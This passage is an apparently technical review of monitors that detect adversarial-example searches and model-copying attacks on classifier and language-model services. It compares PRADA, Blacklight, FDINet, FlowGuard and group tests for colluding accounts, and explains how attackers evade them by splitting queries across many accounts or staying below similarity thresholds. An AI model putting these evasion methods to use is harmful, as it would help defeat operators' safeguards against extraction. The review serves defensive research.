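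That detector had a false positive rate of 0.04% in traffic that mixed attacks with varied benign queries. Attackers who learn how similar two queries can be before they trigger an alarm, and stay just outside that limit, succeeded in 4% of attempts against it, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. *Query Provenance Analysis* argues that a looser threshold alone would not stop such attackers and could increase false alarms.

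### Looking for a trend in the classifier's confidence

Lee and colleagues use the classifier's answers as well as the images to detect attacks. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers and moves gradually towards a wrong label, so the classifier's confidence should drift. They expect no such drift when the images come from a camera in normal use. The operator can measure confidence even if the service returns only labels.

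Their detector works in two phases. The first groups similar queries by comparing image fragments, much as Blacklight does, but with coarser rounding and some added randomness. Its standard for similarity is deliberately loose, so it collects many benign images too. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class that the classifier chose for the first image and lists the classifier's confidence in that class for every image in the group.

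The Ljung–Box test then checks whether confidences close together in the sequence are related. If r₁ is the correlation between each confidence and the next, r₂ the correlation between confidences two queries apart, and so on up to h, the statistic for n queries is

Q = n(n + 2) · (r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)).

If the confidences are unrelated, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025. With 15 queries and h = 1, this happens when r₁ is above 0.525 or below −0.525.

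Two phases produce fewer false alarms because their false positive rates multiply. If the first phase passes on 30% of benign sequences and the second flags 2% of those, only 0.6% of benign sequences cause an alarm. The detection rates also multiply, so each phase has to catch nearly every attack.

The second phase also involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In an experiment with 15-query sequences, a p-value cut-off of 0.01 produced no false alarms but caught only 52% of attack sequences. A cut-off of 0.025 caught all of them and flagged 2% of benign sequences, while 0.05 flagged 5%. The benign sequences were made up of unrelated images, and the false alarm rates are close to those expected from the cut-offs when confidences are unrelated.

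Lee and colleagues compared the full detector with Blacklight on five attacks. For the tuned version of Blacklight, they searched for the settings with the highest accuracy. The table gives their average rates.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: detection | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
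| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Tuning eliminated Blacklight's false positives but lowered its detection rate by 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.37 on ImageNet. The two-phase detector had a higher detection rate than either version of Blacklight, with few or no false positives. This suggests that confidence contains information that image similarity does not.

It is unclear what these rates count, since they do not fit the definitions that the paper gives for this test. Elsewhere the paper defines the false positive rate as the share of benign queries that the detector flags, which fits the CIFAR-10 average better. The benign traffic contained 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills, so a detector that flagged every still and nothing else would have a rate of 0.29. But a rate defined this way should hardly vary between attacks, because the benign traffic was of the same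 kind for each. The reported rates for default Blacklight on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.21 to 0.47.

The evaluation also favours the two-phase detector. Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills among the other images, which removes any gradual change in confidence from one frame to the next. The Ljung–Box test detects that kind of change, so the low false positive rates in the table are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a live camera.

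The experiment with successive stills is more relevant. It used 100 sequences each of attacks, unrelated images, noisy copies of one image, and stills in their original order. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first with the CIFAR-10 settings and then the ImageNet settings.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated images | Noisy copies | Successive stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 / 100 | 0 / 18 | 97 / 76 | 100 / 96 |
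| Blacklight, tuned | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Two-phase detector | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper reports accuracies of 0.26 and 0.28 for default Blacklight in this experiment, but these counts give 0.51 and 0.53. The counts do match the reported detection and false positive rates.

The two-phase detector's perfect score is slightly surprising. The noise in the noisy copies was independent, so their confidences should have been unrelated, and the second phase would flag about 2% of such sequences by chance, or about four of the 200. Perhaps the first phase left some of the sequences ungrouped, so the second phase never tested those.

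False alarms could become a problem over a long period. A camera that sends one frame a minute sends 96 batches of 15 frames a day. If the operator tested each batch separately at a cut-off of 0.025, and the confidences were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm that day would be 1 − 0.975⁹⁶, or about 91%. The actual detector tests overlapping groups, so its alarms would be less independent and the probability lower, but the experiment with 50-frame sequences does not show how much lower.

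### Confidence that rises as a car approaches

Lee and colleagues tested camera stills whose backgrounds overlap heavily. A car that photographs a road sign as it approaches, like the simulated car that caused PRADA's false alarms, might produce a different pattern. The sign gets larger and sharper, so the classifier's confidence may rise from picture to picture. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues report no such test.

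If confidence rose by the same amount from one picture to the next over 15 pictures, r₁ would be 0.8. With h = 1, the formula would then give a Q of 11.7, for a p-value of about 0.0006, far below the cut-off of 0.025. With random variation added, the test would still raise an alarm if the steady rise accounted for more than roughly two thirds of the variance in confidence.

An alarm would also require the first phase to classify the pictures as similar. It might not do so for full camera frames, because the sign changes size and the surroundings move. It is more likely to if the car's software crops the sign and scales it to a fixed size before sending it, as in the German road-sign collection. With 30 pictures of each sign, every approach would then be long enough to test.

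## Should queries be compared within one account or across all of them?

PRADA, ADD and the detector of Chen and colleagues keep a separate record for each account, while Blacklight compares each query with queries from all users. A separate record is easier to interpret because it contains only one customer's images, other customers can't trigger its alarms, and the operator knows whom to block. But an attacker with several accounts can divide the queries so that no record holds enough of them to be detected. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in PRADA.

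Attackers already split their queries across many accounts when they copy language models. Khilar cites a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that describes copying campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### How splitting changes the distances

Suppose each image is a single pixel. An attacker sends three real images, with brightness 10, 100 and 200, and then a computed variant of each that is 3 units brighter. The table shows the minimum distances when one account sends all six images and when two accounts take turns sending them.

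| Record | Images in order | Minimum distances |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 10, 100, 200, 13, 103, 203 | 90, 100, 3, 3, 3 |
| First of two accounts | 10, 200, 103 | 190, 93 |
| Second of two accounts | 100, 13, 203 | 87, 103 |

The three short distances disappear because each variant and its original come from different accounts. The number of distances also falls from five to four, since the first image in each account has no earlier image to be compared with.

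If an attacker assigns images to K accounts at random, the probability that a variant lands in the same account as its original is 1/K. A set of 1,000 queries forms 499,500 pairs, but if the queries are split evenly across 100 accounts, only 4,500 of those pairs (0.9%) fall within a single account. PRADA also runs its test only after it has collected more than 100 distances, so it would never test any of these ten-query accounts.

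Splitting queries across accounts hides a search for an adversarial example less well. All the queries in such a search are variants of one picture, so any account that sends two of them has sent near copies. A detector that reacts to a single near copy can flag that account, but one that averages over 50 neighbours can't test an account with 50 or fewer queries.

Khilar derives a similar dilution for distances over features. The structure factor S measures how concentrated a set of queries is compared with independent benign queries, for which it is 1. If a whole campaign has structure factor S̄ and the attacker divides it at random among K accounts, each account has

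S ≈ 1 + (S̄ − 1)/K.

The structure factor exceeds 1 because of pairs of similar queries. When a campaign is split across K accounts, only about 1/K of the queries similar to a given query are in the same account, so the excess over 1 falls to about 1/K of its original value. A campaign with S̄ = 28 over all its queries would have a structure factor of about 2.35 within each account if split across 20 accounts, or 1.27 if split across 100.

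### The cost of a shared record

Comparing queries across all accounts includes pairs that an attacker has split between accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both approaches using PRADA on an MNIST classifier. PRADA caught none of the queries in a divided attack when it ran separately on each account, but caught 83.1% of them with no false alarms when it ran on all accounts together.

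The pooled test was useless when about 99% of the traffic was benign. It flagged 99.3% of hostile queries, but only 1% of the queries it flagged were hostile, which is the same precision as flagging every query. PRADA calculates one W for the whole record, so an alarm applies to everyone in it. The benign traffic alone may have caused the alarm, because distances from many kinds of customers need not form a bell curve when combined.

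Blacklight avoids this problem by flagging individual queries that match an earlier one. However, false matches become more common as it stores more queries, and queries from two strangers who upload the same popular picture will also match.

Khilar warns that pooling users' queries can open side channels, indirect ways for private information to leak. For example, if a service rejects near copies of any stored image, a user whose picture is rejected on the first attempt may conclude that another customer has sent a similar one.

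### Linking accounts that behave alike

An operator can also try to identify accounts that belong together and pool only their queries. *DAWN* (2019), a model-watermarking paper, suggests linking accounts through query patterns and IP addresses, and requiring a verified phone number or credit card to make new accounts harder to open. Per-account detection makes these measures more effective by forcing attackers to use more accounts. Khilar cites a finding that attackers trying to evade SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

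*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes an early monitor that estimates how much of a model a group of users could have copied together. In one simulated attack with 1,000 queries per user, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five. The experiment did not use images, and an operator can pool the right users only if it already suspects them.

Yao and colleagues' FDINet tries to identify colluding accounts from their query images. It first removes the accounts it classifies as benign. For each remaining pair, it uses a t-test to compare how far, on average, the two accounts' images are from typical training images. If the averages differ significantly (p < 0.05), FDINet treats the accounts as unrelated. Otherwise it treats them as colluding. In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, its accuracy was over 91% for all six attacks.

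That accuracy is calculated over pairs of accounts, but the paper doesn't make clear which pairs. The formula uses all pairs among N clients, and elsewhere in the paper N is the number of colluders. If N means the same here, every pair is a colluding one, and the figure does not show how often FDINet links unrelated accounts. If N instead means all 100 clients, at most 190 of the 4,950 pairs collude, so a test that never linked any accounts would be right about at least 96% of pairs.

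The simulation was also easier for FDINet than a real divided attack would be. Every client sent 50,000 queries, as many as a full attack in the paper's other experiments, so FDINet could have caught each colluder separately. With fewer queries per account, the t-test would detect fewer differences and so link more unrelated accounts.

Similar queries do not prove that the accounts sending them belong to the same person. FDINet had difficulty distinguishing two copying attacks, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, because both used the same photographs. Two attackers who download the same public collection would likewise look like a single attacker.

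Khilar's group test looks for faint similarities among many accounts. It represents each account as a list of numbers describing how its queries differ from ordinary traffic, then calculates the correlation between every pair of lists. Correlations between unrelated accounts are scattered around zero, while those between colluders are shifted in the same direction. The correlation between two colluders may be too weak to notice, but 50 colluders form 1,225 pairs. The test finds the strongest common pattern in the table of correlations and identifies the accounts that contribute most to it.

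Khilar's study is mostly about text, but one part simulates copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. Tests of single accounts were enough when a few accounts sent many queries each. The group test worked best when many accounts sent a few queries each and no more than about 2.3√A of the A accounts were colluding (73 of 1,000). With more colluders, a test of the whole traffic worked best. An operator who doesn't know how an attacker will divide the work would therefore need all three tests.

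### Judging each image without an identity

FlowGuard avoids the choice by scoring each query without using the sender's identity or any earlier queries. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) designed it for classifiers that detect intrusions in energy companies' networks, but tested it only on CIFAR-10 images.

FlowGuard uses a continuous normalising flow, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images through a smooth, reversible process. Running the process backwards turns a query x into noise z₀, which gives the query's log-likelihood:

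log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt.

The first term measures how typical the resulting noise is. The second corrects for how much the process f stretches or compresses the space around the image. FlowGuard blocks a query if its log-likelihood is below a threshold chosen using benign images.

The experiment used two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, that train a generator to produce their queries. The table gives the share of attack queries detected when one account sent them all and when the attacker split them among 100 accounts.

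| Attack | Detector | One account | 100 accounts | False positive rate (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAZE | FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53% |
| MAZE | FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% |
| DisGUIDE | PRADA | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DisGUIDE | FDINet | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DisGUIDE | FlowGuard | 100% | 100% | 17% |

The experiment's set-up explains why PRADA and FlowGuard had different results. Each attack's 200 queries were split across 100 accounts, so each account sent only two, far too few for PRADA's normality test. FlowGuard's scores do not depend on the account, so splitting the queries could not affect them.

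FlowGuard's false positive rate of 17% is a serious problem. If 1% of a service's queries were hostile, only about 5% of the queries it blocked would be hostile. If the errors were independent, an honest customer who sent ten images would have an 84% chance of having at least one blocked. The 17% rate is uncertain because it comes from one run with 200 clean images.

Schwarzer and colleagues limit their conclusions to attacks that use generated images. The flow may well assign a high likelihood to ordinary photographs, and they note that models of this kind sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images.

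### Tests on language-model traffic

Two studies from 2026 test comparing queries across all accounts in more detail, but their main experiments use text. They measure distances between sentence embeddings, so their detection rates do not apply to images.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* compares a window of 1,500 queries, from one or more accounts, with past benign queries. It uses the same distance measure as VarDetect, maximum mean discrepancy. To set the threshold, the operator repeatedly measures the distance between two batches of benign queries and picks the value that 95% of these distances fall below, so the operator doesn't need examples of attacks.

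The detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows. It caught 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile, 93.7% when 10% were hostile, and all of them when 25% or more were. In a test on some of the datasets, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection at the 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%. A very large service would still be difficult to protect. If it received 10 million queries a day, 100,000 hostile queries would be only 1% of its traffic.

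PRADA performed poorly on text. In its original form, it raised alarms for 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers. A version adapted to windows flagged 7.3% of benign windows and caught 49.3% of hostile ones on average. The distances between sentences evidently don't have the shape that PRADA treats as benign.

Khilar used a million real chat messages, treated each IP address as an account, and added a simulated campaign to each week's traffic. The campaign's 50 accounts were each about as active as an ordinary user. Tests of single accounts caught at most 1% of these campaigns. Group tests did much better when the campaign used a dataset on one subject. In 17 later weeks not used to design the tests, three versions caught 86%, 97% and 100% of campaigns made up of mathematics problems, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. In the earlier weeks, the first version caught only 1% of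 campaigns that covered a broad range of subjects.

The traffic-window test was less reliable on this data. Khilar set it for a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. One likely reason is that its developers drew their benign test windows and reference queries from the same collections, while real users' interests change from week to week.

These results also depend on colluders being common. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests, whereas 50 colluders on a service with 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught most campaigns. In one experiment, the detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the share of colluding accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, the colluders' queries would have crossed the detection threshold if the detector had combined exactly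 those accounts.

Other information about the accounts, such as payment or network records, could help identify colluders. Khilar started with 30% of the colluders, as if such records had revealed them, and added the accounts most correlated with them. This recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group, assuming the operator knew the size of the campaign.

Attackers who knew how the monitor worked could lower its detection rate, sometimes to almost zero. But the campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model less than half as much as an easily detected campaign did.

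### The most coordinated honest group

Khilar argues that a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of honest users. Students with the same homework send similar questions in the same week, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. The threshold has to be high enough to avoid flagging these groups, so any campaign that scores below them goes undetected.

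A simple bound makes part of this argument exact. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, some honest group sends queries with the same joint distribution as the attacker's, independently of everyone else. A week with the attack then looks just like an ordinary week in which that group is active. If a test raises an alarm in at most a share α of ordinary weeks,

P(alarm during the attack) = P(alarm when the honest group is active) ≤ α/π.

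If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can catch the attack more than 10% of the time. In the chat data, one detector picked up coordination whether or not it was hostile. It flagged honest-looking groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged actual copying.

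The bound should also apply to images because it uses only probabilities. Khilar's CIFAR-10 simulation also supports the broader argument. In the simulation, some benign accounts formed clusters of ten that sent half their queries from one narrow part of the feature space, and others followed a weekly trend. The table shows how often a combination of single-account, group and whole-traffic tests detected a campaign of 10,000 queries as this benign coordination increased on a scale from 0 to 1.

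| Accounts (colluders) | Attacker's choice of images | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20) | Those with uncertain answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 (20) | Spread over the feature space | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 (100) | Those with uncertain answers | 100% | 67% | 4% | 0% |
| 1,000 (100) | Spread over the feature space | 100% | 38% | 4% | 0% |

A single tight benign cluster was enough to hide the campaign. Such clusters had structure factors of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks, so a threshold that avoided flagging honest users also missed the attacker. Counting how many of an account's images were hard for the classifier helped somewhat, but with 100 accounts this also failed once coordination reached 0.5.

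Khilar's advice to set thresholds from whole past periods of traffic probably carries over too. Mixing accounts from different periods breaks up the honest groups that cause false alarms. In the image simulation with the strongest coordination, thresholds from whole periods gave false alarms 0.6% of the time. When Khilar resampled accounts independently, the rate was 31% for the group test and 100% for the whole-traffic test.

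Each service has to measure how much its honest users coordinate. By one of Khilar's measures, coordination roughly doubled between two periods of the same chat log. The image users were simulated, so they do not show how common tight clusters are on a real image service. There, shops in one chain might photograph the same products, and many people might photograph the same event.

How much it helps to compare queries across accounts also depends on what the detector measures. Apart from the owners of fixed cameras, few groups of honest users send hundreds of tiny variations on one picture, so a shared record of near copies can expose a search for an adversarial image that is split across accounts. An attempt to copy the classifier by querying it with ordinary photographs is harder to expose this way, because many groups of honest users may send photographs that are just as similar to each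 other.
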